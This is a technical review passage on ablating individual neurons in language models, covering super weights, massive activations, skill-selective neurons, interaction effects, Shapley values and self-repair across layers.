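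Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models using the positions Yu and colleagues had identified. In five other models, they removed the largest weights instead, which had no measurable effect. In OLMo-1B, they found nine weight positions that produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 texts they tried.

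Their results also support the point about scoring. Without its super weights, OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The researchers scored these questions by comparing the model's perplexity on the four answers, so the model didn't have to write anything. (The smaller OLMo-1B did fall almost to the level of guessing.)

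A super weight matters because its product with the neuron's activation adds a very large value to one dimension of the residual stream. This value, called a massive activation, appears on certain tokens, usually the first one in the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that, across several model families, massive activations first appear in one layer and residual connections then carry them to deeper layers.

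Later layers learned their weights with this number present. In models that rescale the representation before each block, one huge entry makes all the others small. Suppose a representation has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1 or −1. After rescaling, the large entry is about 64 and the others are about 0.06 in size. Without the large entry, the others would be about 1 after rescaling, or 16 times as large, and the next block would receive an input unlike anything from training.

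This changes what attention does with the token. An attention head's weights over the tokens must add up to 1, so it can't ignore them all. When no token is relevant, a head tends to put most of its weight on one with little content, often the first. Researchers call this token an attention sink. According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026), massive activations and attention sinks together prevent attention from mixing tokens too much. If removing the spike also removes the sink, heads in every later layer would draw in irrelevant information.

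That last step is still uncertain. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, argue that massive activations and attention sinks occur together largely because of how modern transformers are designed. They could separate the two by changing where the rescaling happens. They describe massive activations as "implicit parameters" because these activations produce nearly constant representations that persist across layers.

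An experiment on Llama-3.3-70B fits this account fairly well. Qin and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the model's seven critical units by various factors instead of just zeroing them.

| Factor | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 5.54 | 5.52 | 6.09 | 2,194 | 3,850,230 | 25.8 | 1,296 |

Halving the outputs did almost no harm, and reversing their sign did far less harm than zeroing them. The later layers seem to depend more on the number there being large than on its exact value. Similarly, in the rescaling example, cutting the large entry from 1,000 to 500 would still leave it at about 64 after rescaling. The example doesn't explain why the damage begins so suddenly between 0.5 and 0.3.

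Because the response is flat near the normal value, the gradient can be close to zero for a unit whose complete removal would break the model. When Qin and colleagues ranked units by gradient, zeroing even the top 1,000 raised perplexity only modestly. This may also be why the gradient-based ranking of InstructBLIP needed so many units. Attribution patching could miss such critical units for the same reason.

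Massive activations explain keystone neurons less well. In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing four massive activations breaks the model, but setting them to their averages does no harm, as one would expect if they act as constants. When Ji and colleagues replaced keystone activations with their averages, every score was still zero. They conclude that the model needs the exact value at each token. But they took the averages over generated answers, while massive activations usually occur at the first token of the prompt. If the replacement also covered the prompt, it would have erased them. Keystone sets probably also include neurons unrelated to massive activations, because performance fell steeply in the two Qwen2.5 models that Ji and colleagues tested when they scaled the keystone neurons' outputs even moderately up or down.

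### Setting these units apart in a ranking

A neuron that produces a massive activation can top a criticality ranking without being specialized for any particular ability. Zeroing it causes an enormous Euclidean change at its own layer because the value it adds is so large. It also degrades every ability at the model's output, so a researcher who measures only arithmetic could easily mistake it for an arithmetic neuron.

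The distribution of effects over inputs helps to separate the two, because a neuron needed for every text should have a median effect close to its maximum, unlike one with a rare trigger. Another check is to zero the neuron at every token position except the one with the spike. If the damage disappears, the neuron mattered mainly because of the spike. Mean ablation can serve the same purpose, but only with a separate average for the spike's position, since an average over all tokens would shrink the spike to almost nothing. None of these checks shows that a neuron supports a particular skill, because that requires comparing the effects of its removal on several abilities.

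It is unclear how many single neurons can break a model. The three studies tested sets of neurons chosen by noise sensitivity, activation or gradients, so they could have missed neurons that rank low on those measures but have a large effect. Only Qin and colleagues report results for each critical unit alone. They did this in two small models and averaged the results over texts, which could hide a large effect on a single text. The best evidence that one neuron can break a model comes from super weights. Zeroing a neuron removes its whole output vector, including any super weight in it, so a model that depends on one super weight should have at least one neuron with an extremely high criticality score.

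## Neurons whose removal harms one skill

A skill-like neuron is one whose removal damages one ability a lot and the others little. A criticality score can reveal the large damage, but it can't show that other abilities survive, because it keeps only the largest effect in a set of inputs. Suppose a researcher zeroes two neurons, P and Q, and records the largest drop in the right answer's logit for each of three kinds of question.

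| Neuron | Arithmetic | Grammar | Geography | Score over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Q | 6 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6 |

Neurons P and Q both score 6, and the top input for both is an arithmetic problem. Only the separate columns show that P is a candidate arithmetic neuron and that removing Q damages everything, as with the units whose removal breaks a whole model.

### Testing whether the damage is selective

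To tell P from Q, the researcher needs a separate measure of damage for each task. One suitable measure is the average loss of margin:

D_i(t) = average over x in X_t of [m(x) − m_i(x)]

X_t is a set of inputs for task t. The margin m(x) is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers, and m_i(x) is the same margin when neuron i's activation is set to zero. D_i(t) is negative if removing the neuron helps. The neuron's profile is the set of its D_i(t) values for all tasks. The researcher can also report the maximum for each task, but should then use the same number of inputs per task, because a maximum tends to increase with sample size.

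The control tasks should resemble the target task in length, format and vocabulary, and the correct answer should lead by about the same margin in each. Suppose it leads by 0.5 logits on grammar questions and 3 logits on arithmetic questions, and removing a neuron reduces both leads by 1 logit. The model would then get the grammar questions wrong and the arithmetic questions right, so accuracy would wrongly suggest that the neuron matters only for grammar. Measuring the change in margin avoids this mistake, as does finding another neuron whose removal harms arithmetic but not grammar (a double dissociation).

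The profile also needs a baseline from random neurons in the same layer that have similar activations and output vector lengths. Removing a neuron that adds a lot to the residual stream is likely to have some effect on most tasks, whatever the neuron does.

Held-out problems matter as much here as they do for a single score. If noise gives each neuron a 1 in 10,000 chance of looking selective, about 46 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct will look selective by luck.

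### "Skill neurons" that predict the answer

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) made the best-known use of a similar name in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, but their criterion was whether a neuron's activations predict the right label. They studied RoBERTa-base, a small transformer that fills in missing words, on seven classification tasks. For each task they used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights alone and learns a few extra vectors to place before the text.

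They then calculated each neuron's average activation at one of these extra positions. They counted an above-average activation on a new text as a prediction of one label, and any other activation as a prediction of the other. A neuron's predictivity is the larger of its accuracy and one minus its accuracy, because a neuron that is reliably wrong is as informative as one that is reliably right. They kept the best position for each neuron and averaged over five rounds of prompt tuning. On film reviews, the best single neuron was right about 92% of the time, as often as the whole tuned model.

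A neuron can predict the label without contributing to the answer, so Wang and colleagues also tested whether disturbing the predictive neurons reduced accuracy. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the activations of more and more neurons, starting with the most predictive. Accuracy at classifying tweets by sentiment fell much faster than when they disturbed neurons in random order. It also fell more when they used neuron rankings from other sentiment tasks than when they used rankings from unrelated tasks, so the top-ranked neurons were somewhat selective for sentiment.

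This is still weaker evidence than a profile for each neuron, because the noise disturbed whole sets of neurons. The noise was also the same size for every neuron, so it would overwhelm an activation of 0.1 but hardly affect an activation of 5.

In *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, Ackermann and Ohmer (2023) found such predictive neurons again in RoBERTa and also in the encoder of T5, another language model. They then tested both models on adversarial texts, which are altered slightly to fool a model without changing the meaning. RoBERTa's accuracy on three tasks fell to between 37% and 45%, below chance, while T5's accuracy stayed near 60% on two of them. In T5, but not in RoBERTa, the neurons that predicted labels on ordinary text were still among the most predictive on adversarial text.

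On the adversarial texts, almost every neuron's predictivity also exceeded the model's accuracy. For RoBERTa this follows from the definition, because predictivity can't fall below 50%. Choosing the best of 100 prompt positions, as Ackermann and Ohmer did, raises predictivity further. With 100 test sentences and independent positions, a neuron unrelated to the labels would reach about 64% by chance.

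### One neuron for one Sudoku cell

The clearest skill-like neurons come from a small model that only solves Sudoku. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. Each of its 729 main tokens represents placing one digit in one cell. The model solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

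They searched the 3,456 neurons in the last MLP layer for any that respond to a "naked single", an empty cell where the rules leave only one possible digit. For each neuron and cell, they took the neuron's average activation when the cell had exactly one possible digit and subtracted its highest average for any other number of possible digits. With a cut-off of 3, they found 91 neurons. Of the 81 cells, 71 had one such neuron and 10 had two.

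The researchers tested the effect on 1,000 held-out boards with two naked singles each. On each board, they ablated the neuron, or pair of neurons, belonging to the cell that the model was about to fill. The correct digit's logit fell by 11.4 on average and its probability by 0.59. The logit for the other naked single rose by 0.66, so the model in effect switched to the other cell. The other naked single is an unusually well-matched control, since both placements come from the same board and forward pass and require the same kind of deduction.

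Kniazev and Fijalkow used mean ablation, but zero ablation would probably give nearly the same result. They counted about 1.07 million naked singles in 488,000 board states, or 2.2 per board, so a given cell is a naked single about 3% of the time. If the neuron for that cell is nearly inactive the rest of the time, its mean activation is close to zero.

Before the last MLP layer, the right digit already ranks first among the cell's nine options in 98.77% of naked singles, so earlier layers, not this neuron, identify the digit. The neuron raises the logits of all nine options by nearly the same amount, 3.00 on average, and leaves the logits for other empty cells almost unchanged. The 3.00 figure comes from the weights alone, so it is probably the boost per unit of activation. An activation of about 4 would then account for the drop of 11.4. Removing the neuron therefore stops the model from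 filling the cell.

For most cells, only one neuron was removed, and the damage was large and selective. But the skill is very narrow. The comparison covers only naked singles, so it doesn't show whether the same neuron matters when the model fills that neuron's cell using another kind of reasoning. No single neuron supports naked singles in general, because that ability is spread over all 91 neurons.

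### Grammar and the negative side of a neuron

In general language models, the evidence mostly concerns sets of neurons. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) intervened on 1% of the neurons in each layer, about 4,600 in total in Llama 3.1 8B. They rescaled each neuron's gate values over a text to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then chose the neurons whose distributions were furthest from a bell curve, as measured by Wasserstein distance. These neurons tend to give very different values to similar inputs.

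Kong and colleagues set the gate value to zero only on tokens where it was negative, which silences the neuron on those tokens. The intervention looks minor because Swish is never far below zero.

They compared these neurons with two control groups. The first was an equal number of random neurons, and removing them made almost no difference. The second was made up of the neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions, with more added until removing them raised perplexity by the same amount. This took 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen3 8B. Matching the overall damage makes differences between tasks much easier to interpret.

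The grammar scores come from two collections of sentence pairs, TSE and BLiMP, in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The last column of the table shows the average over eight benchmarks on science, common sense, reading and truthfulness. All figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

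| Model | Neurons changed in each layer | TSE | BLiMP | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Top 1% | −29.2 | −3.7 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Matched 40% | +1.5 | +0.3 | −10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Top 1% | −30.0 | −5.4 | −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Matched 50% | +2.6 | −0.5 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Top 1% | −6.2 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Matched 20% | −2.4 | −1.2 | −1.7 |

Llama and Mistral show a double dissociation. Removing the top 1% of neurons lowered TSE accuracy from about 84% to 55%, close to guessing, while removing the far larger control group left grammar intact and did more harm elsewhere. The evidence for selective damage is clearer in Mistral. In Llama, the drop on BLiMP was no larger than the average drop on the other benchmarks, so the claim depends on TSE.

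TSE covers only subject-verb agreement, reflexives such as "himself", and words such as "any" that usually need a negation, whereas BLiMP covers 67 types of sentence pair. "Grammar" may therefore be too broad a name for what these neurons support. In Qwen, removing the top 1% of neurons harmed grammar and, on average, the other benchmarks more than removing the control group did, so there was no double dissociation.

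Kong and colleagues found that zeroing only the positive gate values of the same neurons in Llama raised perplexity even more than zeroing only the negative ones. They report only perplexity for this comparison, so it isn't clear whether the positive values are equally tied to grammar. Ordinary zero ablation removes both at once, so it could give such a neuron a high criticality score and still hide the selective damage caused by removing the negative values.

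### Language and three kinds of reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports the broadest test of selective damage. The researchers tested six models, with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of the neurons that supported the right answer, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model. They then ablated one task's neurons while the model performed a different task.

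Neurons from another domain are a good control in this design because they are equally numerous and, unlike random neurons, also matter for some task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The effect was most selective for language neurons, whose removal lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on tasks in other domains. For social reasoning neurons, the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

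Those figures come from counterfactual ablation, which uses matched problems with a different answer. The researchers repeated the test in Qwen2.5-32B with mean ablation and zero ablation. Each cell below gives the drop within the domain, then the drop in other domains, in percentage points.

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
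| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The pattern is the same under all three methods, but replacing activations with zero or the mean does much less damage than replacing them with counterfactual values. Counterfactual values push the model towards a wrong answer, so misleading information, rather than the loss of the neurons, causes much of the larger drop. Under zero ablation, the damage is selective but not large. Removing more than a thousand neurons chosen for a physical reasoning task lowers scores on other physical tasks by only 3.7 points.

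The selected sets also overlap less than the word "modular" suggests. Sets for two tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the sets are the same size, they share about 23% of their neurons. Sets for tasks from different domains overlapped by 3.0%.

The grouping is unlikely to come only from shared vocabulary, because GPT-2, which fails the reasoning tasks, showed a division between language and everything else but not between the three kinds of reasoning. How specific the damage is also depends on how many neurons are ablated. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.05% of neurons did 12.9 times as much damage within their domain as elsewhere, but ablating the top 5% did only 2.6 times as much.

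### The search for hallucination neurons

Some claims about specialised neurons concern a fault rather than an ability. Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that a small number of neurons are associated with hallucination, meaning answers that the facts do not support. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues tested this claim in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026).

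The model answered each question ten times, and the researchers kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the contributions of all 348,160 neurons, with a penalty that forces most of the weights to zero. The classifier retained 2 to 10 neurons, depending on the model and the questions. It distinguished the groups very well on biomedical questions but only modestly well on general web questions.

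Suppressing the selected neurons had little effect. The table gives the share of answers that the automatic judge marked correct.

| Model and questions | Intact | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia (9 neurons) | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical (7 neurons) | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

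Cavus and colleagues take the statistically significant drops as support for the view that these neurons play a causal role. However, if the neurons caused hallucinations, suppressing them should have produced more correct answers, not fewer. In Gemma, the random neurons also account for 1.4 of the 2.4 points.

The choice of neurons was also unstable. Across the three question sets in Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the selected set. When neurons are this similar, a classifier limited to a few of them selects somewhat arbitrarily. Retraining on resampled data gave neuron sets that overlapped by 45% to 69% on average, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets. Even so, the classifier trained on trivia questions worked well on biomedical ones.

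Cavus and colleagues conclude that detecting a behaviour is different from locating it. They removed neurons only in sets and didn't test whether other abilities survived. They name a few recurring neurons, including neuron 4146 in layer 16, as candidates for single-neuron ablation. There is good evidence that neurons can help predict hallucinations, but none yet that removing a single neuron affects hallucination while leaving other abilities intact.

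### Evidence that skills are not local

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked whether deleting neurons can leave a network with only one skill. They began with small networks that solve parity problems, in which the answer depends on whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Extra "control" bits indicate which groups to use. The networks learned six simple problems and two harder ones that each combine three of the simple ones.

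Michaud and colleagues ablated each neuron in turn, measured the average change in loss on one of the harder problems, and deleted the neurons with the smallest changes. Accuracy on the chosen problem soon fell, whereas if each skill had its own neurons, the deletions would have preserved that skill and erased the other. Brief further training could restore the chosen skill, and often could then restore part of the other too. That training was too short to teach a harder problem from scratch, so the deleted networks must have kept some of the machinery for both. The overlap between the two skills' neurons varied with the network's random starting weights.

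They could also make the skills more local. They continued training on the chosen problem with a penalty called group lasso, which adds up the lengths of all the neurons' weight vectors:

R = Σ over neurons g of √(sum of the squared weights of g)

Because of the square root, removing some neurons entirely reduces the penalty more than shrinking them all a little. After this training, the chosen skill still worked when more neurons were deleted, and further training could no longer restore the other skill. Whether a skill is local therefore depends on both the skill and how the network was trained.

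Michaud and colleagues used a gradient-based estimate to find the components of Llama-3.2-1B that seemed least important for predicting Python code, then deleted them. After a moderate amount of further training, the model did no better than one with random components deleted. They found no sign of separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons.

This result is weaker evidence against skill-like neurons than it appears. Further training lets the remaining neurons take over the functions of the deleted ones, so it can hide a difference that existed just after the deletion. The estimates also correlated only moderately with the effects of real ablation. Finally, predicting Python is a very broad skill that includes English comments, arithmetic and the names of thousands of functions.

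Zhao and colleagues provide a different kind of opposing evidence. In 22 language tasks, they predicted the right answer from the gradient of each possible answer with respect to each neuron's activation. They ranked the 352,256 neurons of Llama2-7B by how consistently their gradients indicated the right answer, divided the ranking into 5,504 sets of 64, and took a majority vote within each set. In the six tasks they show, accuracy declined only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest sets beat random guessing. They conclude that skill neurons are widely distributed and that different sets can substitute for one another.

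The sets can replace one another as indicators, but Zhao and colleagues didn't remove them in this experiment. Weak indicators can be accurate when combined by majority vote. If 64 neurons were each right 55% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 79% of the time.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect many good indicators. A neuron's gradient is the dot product of its output vector with the gradient for the residual stream just after its layer. The gradients of all neurons in a layer therefore measure the same vector along different directions, and that vector depends on what the later layers do. The gradients of 64 neurons can provide a lot of information about it even if the neurons' activations contribute almost nothing to the answer. Consistent with this, the predictions remained accurate when Zhao and colleagues reworded the instructions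 for one task, but became much worse when they changed the words the model had to answer with.

### What would reconcile the findings

The findings disagree partly because the studies test skills of different sizes. In the Sudoku model, filling one particular cell depends on one or two neurons, while the general ability to use naked singles depends on 91. A researcher who tested only "solving Sudoku" would find the ability spread over the whole network. The studies of grammar and reasoning fall in between. They involve sets of thousands of neurons, and removing a set damages the skill selectively but incompletely.

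Combining the two methods in one model could settle the rest. A researcher could take the 5,504 sets that Zhao and colleagues used, zero each one without further training, and measure the loss of margin on the target skill and on matched control tasks. If zeroing caused large and selective damage for only a few sets, many neurons would carry information about the skill but few would be necessary for it. The researcher could then zero the neurons in those sets one at a time. Moderate damage from many sets would support Michaud and colleagues, especially if it recurred in models trained from different starting weights. If no set caused much damage, the skill could still depend on these neurons jointly, with other sets compensating for the loss of any one.

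## Why a needed neuron can get a low score

Suppose a network's output is the larger of two neurons' activations, and both activations equal 3. Zeroing either neuron leaves the output at 3, so each has a criticality score of 0. Zeroing both lowers the output to 0, so the network needs at least one of them, but zeroing one neuron at a time doesn't show this.

### Interactions between neurons

The interaction between neurons i and j is the effect of removing both, minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone:

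I_ij = Δ_ij − (Δ_i + Δ_j)

Δ is the drop in the readout. In the example, the interaction is 3 − (0 + 0) = 3. A positive interaction means either neuron can compensate for the loss of the other. If the readout were the smaller of the two activations, removing either neuron would lower it by 3, and so would removing both. The interaction would then be 3 − (3 + 3) = −3, and the separate drops would add up to twice the drop from removing both.

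Calculating an interaction requires signed drops. Suppose the output is the first activation minus the second, and both are 3. Removing the first neuron lowers the output by 3, removing the second raises it by 3, and removing both changes nothing. The interaction is therefore 0 − (3 − 3) = 0, which is correct for a network that only adds and subtracts. Unsigned distances would give 0 − (3 + 3) = −6. Criticality scores are unsigned, and two neurons' maxima can come from different inputs, so a researcher can't calculate interactions from a list of scores. Mishra used signed changes in loss to find that single effects didn't add up to group effects, so that finding avoids this problem.

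Testing every pair of neurons takes far more runs than testing every neuron alone. The project *Neuron Persona Library* added and then subtracted the output vector of each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 MLP neurons and recorded how the model answered "Who are you?" This took about 1.9 million replies, including retries. Removing every pair of these neurons once, on a single prompt, would take about 98 billion runs.

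Ablating neurons in pairs may also miss needed ones. If the output is the largest of three activations that all equal 3, removing any one or two of them leaves it unchanged. The four critical units in the small Llama models behaved similarly: perplexity rose drastically only when all four were removed.

A search takes fewer runs if it starts from a component already suspected of being needed. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Gong and colleagues look for backups by removing a main set of components and measuring how much the effect of removing each other component grows. In the two-neuron example, the second neuron's effect rises from 0 to 3 once the first is gone. For neurons, this method takes one extra sweep per starting set instead of a run for every pair. Choosing the starting set is difficult because neither neuron stands out in the first sweep.

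### Shapley values

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides a joint result among the players who produced it. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), a paper on testing neural networks, applies it to neurons by averaging each neuron's marginal contribution, which is the change in the result when that neuron joins a subset of the others. For n neurons, the formula is

φ_i = Σ over subsets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

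Here v(S) is the readout when only the neurons in S are active. The weights make the Shapley value a neuron's average contribution over all orders in which the neurons could be switched on. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron switched on adds 3 and the second adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5. With two neurons, the value is the single-removal effect plus half the interaction, here 0 + 3/2.

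Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used this method on image classifiers. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3, a standard classifier. Exact values require a result for every subset of neurons, and even 20 neurons have 1,048,576 subsets, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values by sampling. They also used a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which takes more samples for neurons that might rank near the top. It found the top neurons orders of magnitude faster than earlier approximations.

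Shapley values don't solve the whole problem. If any one of 100 interchangeable neurons can produce an output of 3, each has a Shapley value of only 0.03, so a neuron with many backups still looks unimportant. Shapley values also average over networks in which most neurons are missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag's method averaged over lesions of this kind in a very small network, where it moved a seemingly irrelevant neuron to the top of the ranking. But in a language model with most of its neurons switched off, a neuron's contribution may have little to do with its normal contribution.

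### Facts that depend on many neurons

Factual recall seems highly redundant. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for the smallest set of layers that LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to get from an entity to one of its attributes. The sets often skipped layers. The models also had several equivalent paths for the same fact, so blocking one path may leave the answer intact.

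A fact can also survive the loss of a neuron without any backup. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up on the right answer. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the right answer's logit, with no interactions between them, and the right answer leads the best wrong answer by 5.5. The model still answers correctly after losing any five of these neurons, but fails after losing a sixth. Removing any one neuron lowers the logit by 1, but a score that only checks whether the answer is right would be zero for all ten.

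Shone and Dunlap reported a similar result in November 2026, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They concluded that facts are distributed across neurons but still readable.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards "John" both when the question is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name. A neuron like this can be clearly connected to a fact even if the model would get the fact right without it.

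The need to change many neurons could mean that their separate effects add up or that other neurons compensate when one is removed. A researcher could tell which by comparing the group's effect on the right answer's logit with the sum of the single-neuron effects. If the two match, the effects simply add up. If the group's effect is much larger, other neurons were compensating for each single loss.

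### Compensation in later layers

In the two-neuron example, both neurons are already active before the ablation. Compensation can also arise when the ablation changes the representation that later components receive, and so changes what they compute. This happens within a single forward pass, without retraining.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used a toy model to separate two forms of the effect. The model's output is x + f, where x is what one component contributes and f is what later components add.

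| | Output with the component | Output without it |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: later components always add −x | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Self-repair: later components add 3 only if x is missing | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

With either erasure or self-repair, removing the component doesn't change the output, so its criticality score there is zero. The score alone can't distinguish a component that contributes nothing to the normal output, as in erasure, from one that supplies all of it, as in self-repair.

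McGrath and colleagues observed compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found something similar between attention heads. When researchers ablated the heads that copy a name to the output, "backup" heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress the name suppressed it less. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed part of such compensation, or self-repair, to normalisation and part to a few late MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head's output and oppose it less when that head is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

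Normalisation can hide the effect of removing a neuron because it rescales whatever remains. Suppose the final representation is (6, 8), one neuron contributed (1, 1) of this, and the right answer's logit is the first number after normalisation. Dividing by the root mean square, 7.07, gives a logit of 0.85. Removing the neuron leaves (5, 7). The logit would fall to 0.71 if the divisor stayed at 7.07, but the divisor falls to 6.08, so the logit is 0.82 and about four-fifths of the drop is hidden. Removing a real neuron usually changes the divisor far less, because the neuron is a much smaller part of a representation with thousands of numbers.

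### Layers that reverse the previous layer

Some compensation may come from what layers do even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream in unablated models, using about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers tended to push in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. At that similarity, if the two vectors have the same length, the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one added. Layers further apart didn't show this pattern.

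Models learn this effect. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The correction was also selective, reversing some directions almost completely and reinforcing a smaller set.

A neuron's criticality score can therefore change when the readout moves by even one layer. Suppose a neuron adds (0, 5) and the next layer responds by adding (0, −1). Removing the neuron changes the representation by 5 at its own layer but by only 4 after the next layer, because the response disappears too. If the next layer completely cancels anything in the direction of the neuron's output vector, almost none of the direct change remains. Removing the neuron could then make a difference only through what other parts of the next layer computed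 from its output.

Patrawala and colleagues studied whole layers, so the size of the correction for a single neuron is unknown. They also didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, where researchers made many of the early observations of self-repair, so those observations need another explanation.

### Is it really repair?

The central claim of *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) is that much of what looks like self-repair is opposition that existed before the ablation. When researchers remove a component, the components that were counteracting its signal have less to counteract.

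The experiments use instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the attribute they gave to the subject, and the analysis kept only the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. The readout is the average logit of the correct answer's tokens (such as "true" and "True") minus that of the wrong answer's tokens.

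The researchers searched the weights for units whose output vectors promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. These units were MLP neurons and single directions in the output of attention heads or MLPs. The researchers then measured which units supported the right verdict on both true and false statements. This left a "core" of one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models.

They disturbed the core by moving its activation in steps along the scale described in the section on replacement values. The steps ran from +1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) and −1 (the opposite statement's value) to −7, well beyond the normal range. At each step, they measured every later unit's contribution by swapping its activation for the one from the partner statement and recording how far the margin fell. A negative contribution means that the unit was pushing the model away from the correct verdict.

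The table follows one opposing neuron per model. The contributions are sums over the true and false versions of a statement, in logits.

| Model | Core neurons | Margin lost at dose −1 | Opposing neuron, intact model | At dose −1 | At dose −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 52.7% | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 53.9% | −2.14 | +1.09 | +3.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 54.9% | −5.74 | −1.01 | +8.73 |
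| Mistral-7B | 2 | 56.6% | −1.52 | +0.07 | +3.17 |

All four neurons oppose the verdict in the intact model and support it at the largest dose. The change is smaller within the normal range, where Qwen's neuron still opposes the verdict and Mistral's barely supports it.

At dose −1, the core carries evidence for the wrong answer, so the loss in margin includes the harm from that evidence. If the margin falls linearly with dose, removing the core's information at dose 0 would reduce the margin by about half as much, or 26% to 28%, which is still a lot for one or two neurons. The combined margin stayed positive in all four models even at dose −1, so a test that recorded only right or wrong answers could have missed much of the damage.

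### A straight line instead of a switch

Between doses of −1 and +1, a later unit's contribution is close to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

λ is the dose, own_r is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information about the answer, and γ_r is how strongly it responds to the core. The paper calls a unit with a negative γ_r a counterweight and one with a positive γ_r a relay. For Gemma's opposing neuron, a line through the values at +1 and −1 gives about −0.5 at dose 0. Removing the core's information would therefore eliminate about three-quarters of the neuron's opposition.

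Sixty-eight of the 81 later units that the core could affect had a slope reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of these were counterweights and 16 were relays, though the proportions depend on how the researchers chose the units. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. The alignment between the core's output vector and a unit's incoming weights predicted the size of the slope fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

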